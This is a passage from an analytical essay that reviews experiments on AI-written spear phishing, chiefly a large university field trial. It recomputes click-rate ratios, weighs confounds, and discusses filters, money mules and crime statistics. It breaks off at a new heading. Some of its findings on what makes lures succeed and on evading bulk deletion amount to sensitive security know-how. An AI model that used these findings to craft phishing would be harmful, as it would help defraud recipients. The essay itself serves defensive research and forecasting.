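If volunteers click at different rates from the public, the ratio of AI to expert success is wrong only if volunteering changes the two click rates by different factors. Suppose volunteers are twice as likely as other people to click any lure. The 54% for each kind of email would then correspond to 27% among the public, and the ratio would still be 1. But if volunteering doubled the click rate for AI emails and multiplied the rate for the experts' emails by only 1.5, the rates among the public would be 27% for AI and 36% for the experts, a ratio of 0.75.

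The click rates in the university trial are almost certainly higher than they would be among the general public. Based on earlier research, Heiding and colleagues expected fewer than 5% of people to click the control email, but 12% did. They take this as a sign that crude phishing still works on busy people. The 12% represents only three clicks, so it could also be chance, or the volunteers may have been unusually willing to click.

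The recruitment method probably raised the click rate for the experts' email, and for any AI email with a similar offer. Some volunteers had joined by responding to a university email that invited them to take part in research, and the experts later emailed them the same kind of invitation. People who routinely ignore such invitations were less likely to be in the trial.

Other features of the trial favoured AI over the experts. Participants supplied their affiliation and field, which the researchers say made it easy for the AI to find the right person, even when the name was common. To write their email, the experts needed to know only that everyone was a student or researcher. An attacker could get the same details from a staff directory, but not from a bare list of email addresses. Many academics also have public pages listing their projects and publications, so the AI probably found more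 information about them than it would about most people. And since the participants had signed up for targeted emails, a stranger's knowledge of their work may have alarmed them less than usual.

However, the volunteers' shared interests helped the experts, because one email could suit everybody. This bias lowers the ratio, at least as an estimate of how AI would compare with a single human-written email in a more varied population. I don't expect the opposing biases to cancel exactly, and the trial provides no way to measure them.

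The click rates may also include people who never saw the emails. According to the preprint, only 60 of the 101 participants clicked or claimed their reward within a week. The other 41 may have read the email and ignored it, or never checked their inbox. If those 41 were spread evenly across the groups, leaving them out would raise every click rate without changing the ratios between groups.

But they could also have hidden a difference between AI and the experts. In the extreme case, none of the 41 looked at the email and each group had about 15 readers. The experts' email and both kinds of AI email would each have fooled 13 or 14 of them. Even a much better lure would only have tied, because there were almost no readers left to fool.

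## A field experiment on 7,700 university staff

The largest test of AI spear phishing avoids the main weakness of the volunteer trials, because its participants didn't choose to take part and couldn't opt out. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent one email to each of 7,741 staff addresses at TU Braunschweig, a German technical university, as part of the university's compulsory phishing training. The recipients included researchers, administrators, technicians and student employees. The elected staff council approved the experiment but required the study team to record clicks anonymously.

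The paper's headline result is that AI-written spear phishing "almost triples" the click rate of generic phishing. A fairer comparison within the same data gives a ratio of about 1.8. In the same experiment, emails that one person tailored to individuals got more than twice the click rate of the AI-written ones.

### Who received which email

The researchers collected staff addresses and searched the web for each one, as an attacker might. They found public information about 4,010 people and none about the other 3,731. Without information to tailor an email, they sent those 3,731 people generic phishing. A random half got a version written by AI, and the rest got one written by a human.

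Of the 4,010 people with public information, the researchers randomly chose 100 to receive spear phishing written by a human. They divided the remaining 3,910 into three groups of about equal size by the length of the profile AI had compiled on each person. From each group, they randomly chose 200 people to receive generic emails, 100 for each of the two versions. The other 3,310 people received AI spear phishing.

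| Email | How the researchers produced it | Clicked | Click rate (share of messages delivered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI spear | Had AI profile each person and write them a separate email | 330 of 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Human spear | Had a senior researcher spend seven minutes on each person | 24 of 99 | 24.2% |
| AI generic | Had GPT-4o draft three emails and picked one, a survey invitation | 65 of 1,735 | 3.7% |
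| Human generic | Adapted a password-reset email from earlier training | 79 of 1,918 | 4.1% |

The researchers wrote the AI spear emails with small models that they could run on their own hardware. One model extracted details about the person from up to five web pages, a second compiled the profile, and a third chose an invented sender and wrote the email. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than leading models have. The researchers wanted to imitate an attacker who avoids commercial AI services for secrecy, and the university's privacy rules also prevented them from using those services.

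Czybik and colleagues report a 10.0% click rate for AI spear phishing, slightly lower than the rate in the table. They say that their click rates are shares of delivered emails, which is true for the other three kinds. But the 10.0% is 330 clicks divided by the 3,310 emails sent. Dividing by the 3,177 delivered gives 10.4%.

### Where "almost triples" comes from

The exact ratio behind the headline is 2.74, based on 354 clicks on 3,276 spear emails and 144 clicks on 3,653 generic ones. Those 354 clicks include 24 on emails written by a human. Without them, the ratio for AI falls to 2.6. *AI Goes Phishing*, the press release from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, calls AI phishing "three times as effective" as generic phishing in its headline but says 2.4 times in its text. The lower figure matches the paper's 10.0% divided by the 4.1% for the human generic email.

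A bigger problem is that the two kinds of email went to different people. All the spear emails went to people with public information, but 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without any. People with public information clicked on 5.9% of the generic emails delivered to them, compared with 3.6% for people without. Tailoring can't explain that ratio of 1.6 (95% interval about 1.1 to 2.4), because both groups were sent the same messages.

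Unused accounts may explain part of this difference. About 17% of the generic emails to people without public information failed to arrive, compared with 4% of the AI spear emails. Some addresses that accepted the email may also have belonged to people who had left or rarely checked their inbox.

A fair comparison is possible using the 600 people who received generic emails even though public information about them was available. Czybik and colleagues included this group to check for this bias. They report its results separately in an appendix but pool them with everyone else's in the headline figure.

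| Spear emails | Generic emails | Success ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI and human: 354 of 3,276 | Everyone: 144 of 3,653 | 2.74 (the paper's figure) |
| AI only: 330 of 3,177 | Everyone: 144 of 3,653 | 2.6 |
| AI only: 330 of 3,177 | People with public information: 32 of 547 | 1.8 (1.25 to 2.5) |
| AI only: 330 of 3,177 | The same people, AI generic only: 18 of 264 | 1.5 (0.96 to 2.4) |
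| AI only: 330 of 3,177 | The same people, human generic only: 14 of 283 | 2.1 (1.25 to 3.5) |

Only the first ratio comes from the paper. The others are new calculations from its counts. The best estimate of these is 1.8, because it compares similar people and uses both generic emails. Czybik and colleagues also report the 2.74-fold gain specifically for "users with public information", but the fair comparison for those users gives 1.8.

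Among people with public information, 96% of the AI spear emails were delivered, but only 88% of the AI generic ones were. Random assignment should have given each group a similar share of dead addresses, so something about the emails or how the researchers sent them probably affected delivery too. Counting all emails sent, rather than only those delivered, avoids this problem and raises the ratio only from 1.8 to 1.9.

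The ratio of 1.5 compares AI spear phishing with AI generic phishing, and its interval just includes 1. Only 18 people in this group clicked the AI generic email, so the estimate is imprecise. On this comparison alone, tailoring might have added nothing, or it might have doubled the click rate.

Even 1.8 times as many clicks would matter to criminals who now send generic phishing, since the AI emails cost about three cents each. But the fair comparison gives about 78 extra clicks for every 100 that generic phishing gets, while someone who took "almost triples" at face value would expect 174.

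### One email can't stand for a whole kind of author

The two generic emails had similar click rates overall, 3.7% for the AI version and 4.1% for the human one. But the experiment had only one generic email of each kind, and the AI email invited staff to take a survey about communication at the university, while the human one told them to change a password. The effect of the author can't be separated from the effect of the topic, so the similar rates don't show that AI and humans are equally good at generic phishing.

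The human email was also at a disadvantage because it closely resembled the password emails that the university had used to train its staff in 2024, so some recipients had already practised on something similar. The human might have done better relative to the AI if the human had written a survey invitation or the AI had written a password reset.

The psychologists Wells and Windschitl described this problem in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999), warning that an experiment with one example of each category has an effective sample size of one, however many people take part. In one of their examples, studies of whether jurors find child witnesses less credible than adults had contradicted one another, and most had used a single child and a single adult. When Wells and other colleagues had participants judge 14 eight-year-old, 14 twelve-year-old and 14 adult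 witnesses, credibility varied far more within each age group than between them, so the earlier studies had mainly measured whether one child was more convincing than one adult.

Phishing emails vary at least as much. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed ten lures that UC San Diego Health sent to more than 19,500 employees in 2023. The share of recipients who clicked ranged from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about a new vacation policy. Even the least-used lure went to nearly 5,000 people, so chance explains very little of this range.

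Knowing the general theme doesn't help much either. The vacation email and an email about enrolling for benefits both appeared to come from human resources, but the benefits email had a click rate of only 7.6%.

In 31 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten lures, one lure did at least 1.8 times as well as the other. In the median pair, the better lure did about three times as well. All ten were templates from the same security company. If someone picked two of them at random and labelled one "AI" and the other "human", the "AI" lure would do at least 1.8 times as well about a third of the time.

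Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found a smaller but still large difference when they averaged over several lures. They sent one of 19 templates to each of 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. Security staff had rated each template's difficulty by how many warning signs it contained and how well it fitted the company's usual emails. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy lures sent and 15.0% of the hard ones, a ratio of 2.1. Dameff (2025), one of Ho's co-authors, said in the talk *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!"

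This weakens the 1.8 estimate too. The AI spear group received thousands of different emails, so one unusually good or bad email hardly affects its average. But the estimate compares that average with only two generic emails, one of which was a password reset. At UC San Diego Health, each of the eight other lures got at least four times as many clicks per recipient as the two password lures did. The AI spear emails in Braunschweig did only 2.1 times as well as the password reset. If staff there respond to topics similarly, an attacker could have done better than the AI spear emails by choosing a better topic for a generic email.

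That is uncertain, because password lures may not be as weak in Braunschweig as in San Diego. The university's two password campaigns in 2024 drew clicks on 5.3% and 7.0% of delivered emails, compared with 4.1% in the experiment. The comparison is rough because the campaigns went to different groups of staff. Still, a generic email with a 7.0% click rate would have reduced the AI's advantage to about 1.5.

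The AI spear emails also differed from the generic ones in topic, and were mostly conference invitations, requests to collaborate and seminar announcements. The 1.8-fold gain therefore combines the effects of personal details and more attractive topics. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed a group that received the same kinds of email without the personal details.

A comparison of AI and human phishing would still be noisy with ten lures from each. If the two were equally good, chose their own topics, and wrote lures that varied as much as those Ho and colleagues analysed, the measured ratio between their typical click rates could easily fall anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.3. Asking both to write about the same topics would remove much of this noise, so an experimenter with room for only a few lures should match the topics first.

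### A researcher with seven minutes beat the AI

The human-written spear-phishing emails allow a better test of AI against a human writer. The researcher wrote a different email for each of the 100 people, so the result doesn't depend on one topic that happened to work well. The researcher also used the same invented senders as the AI, so the emails covered similar topics. The recipients were chosen at random from everyone with public information, so both groups contained similar people.

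For each email, the writer, who had expertise in phishing, kept strictly to five minutes of looking through five websites and two minutes of writing. The whole set took 11 hours and 40 minutes. The AI took about 45 seconds per email on a single graphics processor.

The click rate for the AI emails was 0.43 times the rate for the human ones, with a 95% interval of about 0.30 to 0.62, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Its size is less certain because only 24 people clicked a human email. The true click rate for the human writer's emails could plausibly be from 17% to 34%.

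This result differs sharply from the tie that Heiding and colleagues found among volunteers, where only the AI tailored its emails. In Braunschweig, the human could also tailor emails, using the same kind of public information, and the AI's emails did worse. Supporters of a small update would predict this, although the weaker models in Braunschweig could also explain the difference.

One person wrote all the human emails, so this result has a version of the one-template problem. That person, a senior security researcher who knows academic life, is probably better than most criminals at writing to academics. An average fraudster with seven minutes per target might do no better than the AI, but the experiment didn't test this.

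In the two comparisons, persuasion uplift depended on what the models replaced. For a criminal who would otherwise send generic phishing to thousands of people, the uplift was about 1.8. For one who would otherwise have a skilled person write to a hundred chosen targets, switching to these models would have more than halved the clicks.

### Would stronger models close the gap?

Czybik and colleagues expect that better models would have got more clicks, and call their results a lower bound. The human spear emails did about 4.1 times as well as the generic emails sent to similar people. If a stronger model could match the human writer, AI's gain over generic phishing would rise from 1.8 times to about 4.1 times.

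There is good reason to expect some improvement. After reviewing the emails, the researchers concluded that the main weakness was the quality of the profiles. The smallest model, with three billion parameters, extracted facts from web pages in the first step. Anything it missed or got wrong affected every later step, however well the last model wrote. Larger models are usually much more reliable at extracting facts about the right person.

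The direct evidence is thin, though. The researchers tried ChatGPT on a few people who had consented, and found that it produced better profiles than the small models did. They didn't report any clicks from this trial, so it shows that ChatGPT would improve the profiles used to write the emails, but not how much better the emails would be.

Results from other experiments are mixed. Heiding and colleagues found that stronger models tied with human experts, but the human competition was weaker. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a Utrecht University thesis based on a simulated campaign at a professional services firm, found no significant difference between GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. According to KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* (2026), AI messages in a new study fooled people about 28% of the time, and human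 ones 21%. But the article doesn't name the model or describe how the researchers tested people, so the figures deserve little weight for now.

The reply is probably right about the direction. The 0.43 is an estimate for models that were small even when the researchers chose them, so a forecaster shouldn't apply it to the best models of late 2026. But the experiment also gives no basis for assuming a tie, let alone a win for AI.

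The researchers also describe the human emails as an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve, but that doesn't follow. One researcher wrote the emails, spending seven minutes on each. They are a useful benchmark, but a person who spent an hour on each might have done better, and so might a future model.

Czybik and colleagues give two further reasons why real click rates could be higher: the university had warned staff about the exercise, and it trains them regularly. Both would probably lower click rates for every kind of email, so we can infer little from them about the ratio of click rates between AI and human emails.

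### Longer profiles, fewer clicks

AI spear emails did worst against the people with the most information online, the opposite of what one might expect. People with the shortest profiles clicked on 12.7% of the emails delivered to them, compared with 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for people with the longest profiles. The drop is far too large to be due to chance.

People with the longest profiles didn't seem more cautious in general. They clicked the generic emails about as often as the others did.

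| Length of profile | AI spear click rate | Generic click rate (both emails) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) |
| Long | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |

Among people with long profiles, AI spear phishing was clicked 1.2 times as often as generic phishing, with an interval of about 0.6 to 2.2. The ratio was 2.0 for the other two groups combined, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3.1. Tailoring may therefore have added almost nothing against people with long profiles, but the generic emails got so few clicks that the difference between the two ratios could be due to chance.

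Czybik and colleagues think the models handled long profiles badly. The AI repeated facts directly when it had only a few, but with many it paraphrased more and drifted away from the person's interests. They measured this by comparing the most frequent words in each profile with those in the resulting email. In the long-profile group, 70% of emails shared very little vocabulary with the profile, compared with 65% in the short-profile group. That difference seems too small to have halved the click rate by itself.

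A better explanation may be that academics with long public records have learned to ignore unsolicited conference invitations and requests to collaborate, which they probably receive often. The AI usually wrote these kinds of email. This would explain why the same people still clicked the generic emails at a normal rate.

Click rates for the human spear emails in each group would help decide between these explanations. If people with long profiles often clicked those emails, the problem was probably the models, and if they ignored them too, it was probably the topics. The paper gives only the combined result for all 99 delivered human emails, and about 33 people per group would be too few for a firm answer anyway.

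Results from other studies are mixed on whether more detail helps. In the Utrecht thesis, more people completed the requested action when emails were tailored to the organisation than when they were tailored to the individual. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 180 American workers, found that AI-written lures seemed more convincing as they included more personal detail. But the participants had supplied those details themselves, so most were presumably right. Participants said that wrong or vague details made them more suspicious, and an AI that has to gather details about someone from five web pages will make that kind of mistake more often.

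## Simulated campaigns and real attacks

A simulated campaign differs from a real attack in ways that both raise and lower the click rate. TU Braunschweig told its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably reduced clicks. It also exempted the emails from its spam filter, which could only have increased clicks. Forecasters have to correct for every such difference to predict how many people will click, but if they only want the ratio of AI to human success rates, they can ignore those that affect both kinds of lure equally.

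| What the simulation changes | Likely effect on clicks | Could it change the success ratio? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff expect a test | Fewer | Yes, if they have learned to spot one kind of lure better |
| Emails skip the spam filter | More per message sent | Yes, if the filter would stop one kind more often |
| Researchers avoid harmful or upsetting content | Fewer | Probably not, if both writers follow the same rules |
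| The sender never follows up | Fewer | Yes, because AI makes replies cheap |
| The attacker doesn't learn from results | Fewer | Yes, because AI can produce new versions quickly |
| Security staff don't remove lures that someone reports | More | Yes, because identical emails are easier to find and remove |

The content rules mattered little in Braunschweig, where the researchers read all the emails and removed only four. They sent the rest during working hours, which may have affected the click rate but shouldn't have favoured either AI or human lures.

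### How much preparation protects people

*Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019) reports a 2015 Dutch experiment that shows roughly how much preparation can reduce clicks. The researchers divided 10,929 employees of the Ministry of Economic Affairs into four groups. One group received three weekly emails about what phishing is, how to recognise it and what to do about it. Another received a simulated phishing email and, at the end of the day, a message explaining that it was fake. A third group received both, and the control group received neither.

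Twelve days after the last information email, everyone received the same lure about a full mailbox. The researchers randomly assigned 184 whole organisational units, so that people who worked together would be in the same group and couldn't warn those in another group.

| Group | Clicked (share of messages sent) | Entered a password (share of messages sent) | Entered a password (share of those who clicked) |
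|---|---|---|---|
| Control | About 33% | 22% | 68% |
| Information | About 26% | 16% | 64% |
| Experience | About 24% | 14% | 58% |
| Both | About 24% | 13% | 54% |

Information reduced password submissions by about a quarter, and experience reduced them by about a third. Doing both was hardly better than experience alone.

The true effects may be larger. A notice in one division revealed that the first simulated email was fake, so the control group there had some warning. When Baillon and colleagues left out that division, which had 27% of the employees, their adjusted estimate of the reduction in password submissions due to experience rose from 8 to 11 percentage points.

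The choice of lure may have mattered as much as the preparation. Among employees who received both simulated emails, about 15% clicked the first and more than 20% clicked the second, even though they had already learned that the first was fake. The researchers suggest that the second email was harder to spot, or that the quick explanation after the first email stopped some people from clicking that one.

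Czybik and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people click less when warned. It doesn't quite show that, because the Dutch ministry taught people about phishing without telling any group that a test was coming. The Braunschweig briefing, given one to three weeks before the lures, linked to training materials, announced the exercise and told staff to delete suspicious emails. An announced test probably makes people more careful than information alone, so the Dutch figures may understate the effect of the briefing. They also can't show whether preparation changes the success ratio, since no AI wrote any of the Dutch lures.

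### Is the Braunschweig result a lower bound?

Czybik and colleagues call their click rates a lower bound. They conclude that in other environments click rates are probably higher and "the impact of personalization even greater".

The warning probably lowered the click rate in Braunschweig. In the Dutch experiment, employees who received information clicked about 0.8 times as often as the control group. If the warning had the same effect in Braunschweig, recipients would have clicked on about 13% of the delivered AI spear-phishing messages without it, instead of 10.4%.

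But the figure can't be treated as a lower bound, because exempting the emails from the filter could have made it too high. When Czybik and colleagues tested their emails against the university's filter, it flagged only 1 of 3,949. This is strong evidence that the filter couldn't recognise the lures by their wording. It is weaker evidence about a criminal campaign, because the links in these emails led to a harmless training page, whereas security companies find and block real phishing pages, often within hours. The researchers also note that their sender names followed a pattern that a filter could have reliably blocked once someone had noticed it.

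The click rate for AI spear phishing also covers only the 52% of staff with public information. An organisation whose staff are harder to find online could easily have a lower rate across its whole workforce. The researchers warn against extrapolating their results to other institutions, which is hard to reconcile with calling them a lower bound.

Their claim about personalisation is weaker still. If the briefing reduced clicks on every kind of lure by the same factor, removing it would widen the gap between AI spear phishing and generic phishing, among people with public information, from about 4.5 to 5.7 percentage points. AI spear phishing would still succeed 1.8 times as often as generic phishing.

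The ratio would change if the briefing worked better against one kind of lure. It may well have worked better against generic phishing, since the university had trained its staff with password emails much like the generic one in the experiment. If removing the briefing raised generic clicks by 50% and AI clicks by 25%, the ratio would fall from 1.8 to 1.5. The briefing may instead have worked better against the AI lures, because people who expect a test may be especially suspicious of a stranger who knows about their work. So 10.4% is a plausible low estimate for similar staff who have had no warning, but the ratio for them could be lower than 1.8.

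Filters could change the ratio too. AI can remove the spelling mistakes and repeated phrases that help filters recognise bulk phishing, but it may leave traces of its own. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025) reports that a classifier detected AI phishing with 96% accuracy, using features such as sentence structure and the number of commands. Teesside University lists limits including a sample of only 63 emails and a single AI model. Many honest people also write emails with AI, so a filter that blocked anything in an AI style would block a lot of legitimate mail.

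### What happens after the first email

Each person in Braunschweig received one email and no follow-up. Real fraudsters can answer questions and try again. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes investment fraudsters who use AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. Replies take a human fraudster time, but AI can write them very cheaply, so tests with a single email probably understate cost uplift. They may also understate persuasion uplift, but that depends on how well AI handles a conversation, which these tests don't measure.

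Real attackers can also drop lures that fail and send more of those that work. Czybik and colleagues chose their models from a small sample of emails and didn't tune the system to get more clicks. A criminal group that kept improving its system could do better, and AI makes it easy to try many versions. A human writer could learn from results too, but would take longer to produce each new version.

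When one employee reports a generic lure in a real attack, the security team can search for identical copies and delete them before most people have read them. This works poorly if every recipient gets a different message. In June 2026 the security company Huntress reported that no two lures were identical across hundreds of incidents, according to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026). A simulation in which nobody deletes the generic emails therefore overstates how well generic phishing works. This is probably the best reason to think AI's advantage over generic phishing is larger in real attacks than the 1.8 measured in Braunschweig.

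### How much real phishing is written with AI?

Researchers usually can't ask criminals whether they used AI to write an email, so they estimate AI use from the text. For *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the email security company Barracuda ran a detector on malicious and unwanted emails from 2022 to 2025. It assumed that humans had written nearly everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it used the share of those earlier emails that the detector flagged to estimate the false alarm rate. By April 2025, the detector attributed 51% of spam to AI. For business email compromise, the share was only about 14%.

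Other estimates differ widely. The security company VIPRE attributed 40% of business email compromise messages to AI, according to Security Magazine. AutoSPF quotes the EU's cybersecurity agency as saying that AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up more than 80% of observed social engineering (manipulating people to get access or information). Hoxhunt put the AI share of phishing that got past filters in 2024 below 5%. No single number describes the AI share of all phishing, because these estimates cover different kinds of message and different periods, and they may differ on whether an email that AI merely polished counts as AI-written.

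In early 2025, most AI phishing was probably less sophisticated than what the experiments tested. The lead author on the research with Barracuda told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to fix typos and grammar, not to change their strategy. The experiments tested systems that research each person and write them a separate email. Huntress's report suggests that criminals' use of AI is changing. It found a 1,380% increase in device-code phishing, in which the victim approves the attacker's login by entering a code, in the first four months of 2026 compared with the second half of 2025. Axios says the report links much of this increase to subscription services that sell criminals technical infrastructure and AI tools together. Because these services provide more than writing tools, the increase can't be credited to better writing alone.

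AI developers can see what people ask their own models to write, but they usually can't see who receives the result or falls for it, and they see nothing when criminals run an open model on their own computers. Microsoft, which develops AI and also runs a large email service, had documented 225 samples of AI-generated content from state-backed groups by July 2025, up from none two years earlier, according to Paubox. The increase suggests that these groups adopted AI, though Microsoft may also have looked harder, and the count doesn't measure how often the content succeeded.

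Commentators often treat the adoption and effectiveness of AI phishing as a single finding. For example, Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer*, an advice column from August 2026, has the summary "Yes, AI phishing is more effective and widespread". Counting AI emails supports only the claim that AI phishing is widespread.

To get a success ratio from real attacks, researchers would also need to know how many of the successful ones used AI. If AI writes a share *a* of all attempts and a share *s* of the successful ones, then

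success ratio = [s ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ [a ÷ (1 − a)].

Suppose AI writes 14% of business email compromise messages. If it also writes 14% of the successful ones, the ratio of its success rate to people's is 1. If it writes 25% of the successful ones, the ratio is about 2. AI could write nearly all phishing without being any more persuasive than people.

### What crime complaints can show

The FBI's count of complaints that mention AI is a poor basis for estimating *s*, probably because victims rarely know how a criminal wrote an email. In 2025, only 135 of 24,768 complaints about business email compromise (0.5%) mentioned AI. Combined with the 14% estimate for attempts, this would make AI messages about 30 times less successful than human ones, which is implausible.

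The same data can also lead to overestimates of AI's effect. The average loss was about $12,800 in phishing complaints that mentioned AI, compared with $1,100 in all phishing complaints. This doesn't show that AI makes phishing 11 times as damaging, because people who lose a lot of money have more reason to find out how it happened, and victims are probably more likely to notice a cloned voice or fake video than AI-written text.

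Trends over time are no easier to interpret.

| Year | Phishing and spoofing complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 298,878 | $18.7 million | $63 |
| 2024 | 193,407 | $70.0 million | $362 |
| 2025 | 191,561 | $215.8 million | $1,127 |

Phishing losses reported to the FBI rose more than elevenfold in two years, while complaints fell by over a third. People could cite the losses as evidence that AI has transformed phishing, or the complaints as evidence that it hasn't, but neither figure is a success rate, because the FBI doesn't know how many phishing messages criminals sent. The average loss per complaint could have risen because criminals chose richer victims, because a few people lost very large sums, or because people stopped reporting emails when they had lost no money.

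The security company Cofense's figures on volume don't fill the gap, because they count only phishing emails that filters caught. Filters caught one every 19 seconds in 2025, compared with one every 42 seconds in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Drives Doubling of Phishing Attacks in a Year*. Criminals may have sent twice as many, or filters may have caught a larger share.

Total fraud losses depend on much more than phishing. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud to organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams, so part of the growth in losses could come from more forced labour. Many victims also never report the crime. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148 billion to online crime in 2025, more than seven times what they reported to the FBI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated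 $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Because so much crime goes unreported, even a small increase in victims' willingness to report it could be mistaken for a large rise in crime.

### Is writing what holds attackers back?

Even if AI made real lures more successful, criminals would earn more only if they could use the extra passwords. In *Phishing and Money Mules*, Florêncio and Herley argue that the "true bottleneck in online fraud" is recruiting mules to pass on the stolen money. In its simplest form, their argument is

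completed thefts = the smaller of (accounts stolen) and (transfers that mules can handle).

A gang with 10,000 stolen accounts and enough money mules for 100 transfers can complete 100 thefts. If better lures bring it 20,000 accounts, it can still complete only 100. It might earn slightly more by choosing the richest accounts from the larger pool, but it already had 10,000 to choose from.

A case in the FBI's report fits this argument. In March 2025, criminals tricked an older person buying a property in Missouri into wiring $1.3 million to a bank account. The account's owner was also a fraud victim, and the criminals had told them to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI had the account frozen. A month later, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account, and its bank recalled the money because of the earlier freeze. The criminals had deceived the city but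 got nothing from it, apparently because they had reused a mule account that the bank was already watching.

The bureau's wider figures also show how much depends on this stage. In 2025 its recovery team acted on 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze 58% of the money. But the $1.16 billion was only about 6% of all reported losses, and the team can act only when victims report quickly and the money is traceable.

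Other evidence suggests that mules are no longer so scarce. The FBI says that a single account takeover can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts at several banks, so some gangs must control dozens of accounts. The bottleneck argument also doesn't apply to victims who send the money themselves in a form that no bank can reverse, such as cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency was involved in $11.4 billion of the losses reported in 2025, more than half of the total.

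*On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012) reports a different objection from the journalist Brian Krebs, who argued that the main victims of stolen banking passwords are small and medium-sized businesses, which are liable for the losses themselves. Thieves still need somewhere to send the money, whoever bears the loss. The objection matters more for who is worth attacking, since a business account may hold enough to make each scarce mule much more profitable.

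Criminals' discussions partly support the bottleneck argument. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divides posts on Dread, an underground forum, into six stages of fraud. It found only 8 AI-related events out of more than 1,000 in the stages where criminals carry out the fraud and extract the money. AI came up mostly in the earlier stages, when people were acquiring tools and learning techniques. This suggests that AI has helped more with preparation than with cashing out, though criminals may use AI to move money without posting about it.

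*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), another study of cybercrime forums, found that criminals use generative AI but found little evidence that it makes a significant difference. It also suggests that the supply of victims is another limit, since some romance scammers complained that AI chatbots were outcompeting them. If more scammers compete for the same people, the number of messages can grow much faster than the number of victims.

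The best reply is that cheaper personalisation lets attackers target people they previously ignored. Czybik and colleagues describe AI spear phishing as a middle ground between mass emails and carefully prepared attacks on a few important people. They also note that an intruder often needs only one successful compromise to enter an organisation's network. Someone who wants to steal files or spy doesn't need a money mule.

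How much AI helps such an intruder depends on the number of targets. If each recipient clicks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one click among *n* people is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The Braunschweig click rates for people with public information were 5.9% for generic phishing and 10.4% for AI spear phishing. At those rates, an attack on 50 people gets at least one click 95% of the time with a generic lure and more than 99% of the time with AI, so tailoring hardly matters. Against five people, tailoring raises the chance from 26% to 42%. These figures are only illustrative, because a click isn't yet a break-in and colleagues may warn one another. But they suggest that the new targets are mainly small firms and small teams, where a generic lure would usually fail and a human attacker would rarely have thought it worth spending seven minutes on each person.

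## Ratings, clicks, credentials and money

Phishing experiments measure different steps towards a loss. Some researchers ask participants how convincing an email looks, others count clicks, and a few count people who type in a password. The estimates of how much money AI and human lures earn come from a model, not observed thefts.

AI's advantage was about the same for clicks and passwords in a large experiment that counted both. AI does much better in ratings and profit estimates, but the rating study that favours it used weak comparison emails, and the profit estimates depend mostly on the time AI saves.

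### Rating an email is not the same as falling for it

Francia and colleagues had GPT-4o write eight phishing emails for each of their 180 participants, with four levels of personal detail. The first level included only the person's workplace. The second added their name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a coworker and a shared project. Participants rated how convincing each email was from 0 to 100, then chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

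From the first level to the fourth, the average rating rose from 57 to 64, and the share of answers that chose the link rose from 32% to 43%, a success ratio of 1.35. The paper also gives an odds ratio of 2.29, which compares odds rather than percentages, so it doesn't mean that detail more than doubled the clicks.

AI wrote all the emails, so the study measures how much personal detail helps, not how much AI does. The participants also knew that every email was simulated phishing, so they could only guess what they would have done if deceived. They chose the link 37% of the time, whereas recipients in Braunschweig clicked on about 10% of the AI spear-phishing emails delivered to them. The gap may partly reflect differences in the people and emails, but a click in a survey also has no consequences, and participants couldn't simply ignore an email, as busy people often do.

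The survey is more useful for its hints about what people do when they don't click. Among the answers that didn't involve clicking, the share choosing to report the email fell from 37% at the first level to 28% at the fourth, while the share choosing to delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave this way at work, personal detail also helps an attacker by making reports less likely, because security staff can't remove a lure that nobody reports.

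*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* compares AI emails with other phishing. Its researchers generated the AI emails from public Instagram posts and took the comparison emails from a database of phishing that people had reported. They showed 35 of each to 70 people, who also saw some genuine office emails. The paper reports an average suspicion score of 2.75 out of 5 for the AI emails and 4.44 for the reported phishing. Participants found the AI emails slightly less suspicious than even the genuine ones, which scored 3.11.

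The comparison behind this apparently huge win for AI was weak. An email enters such a database only after someone has recognised it as phishing, so the best human lures are probably missing. The reported emails were also barely personalised. The researchers used AI models to pick out the spear phishing among them, and the same kind of AI judges then found personalisation in only 8.6% of those picked. The result is good evidence that AI can write something more plausible than the phishing people report, but weak evidence of how AI compares with a skilled writer.

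The raters also weren't the people the AI had written to. A stranger can judge whether an email looks personal but, unlike the intended recipient, can't tell that it names the wrong hobby or a friend who doesn't exist. Francia's participants often gave wrong details as a reason for suspicion. The strangers' ratings therefore probably understate how suspicious real targets would be of emails containing mistakes, and may also understate how much accurate details would reassure them.

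### Clicks and passwords at an American university

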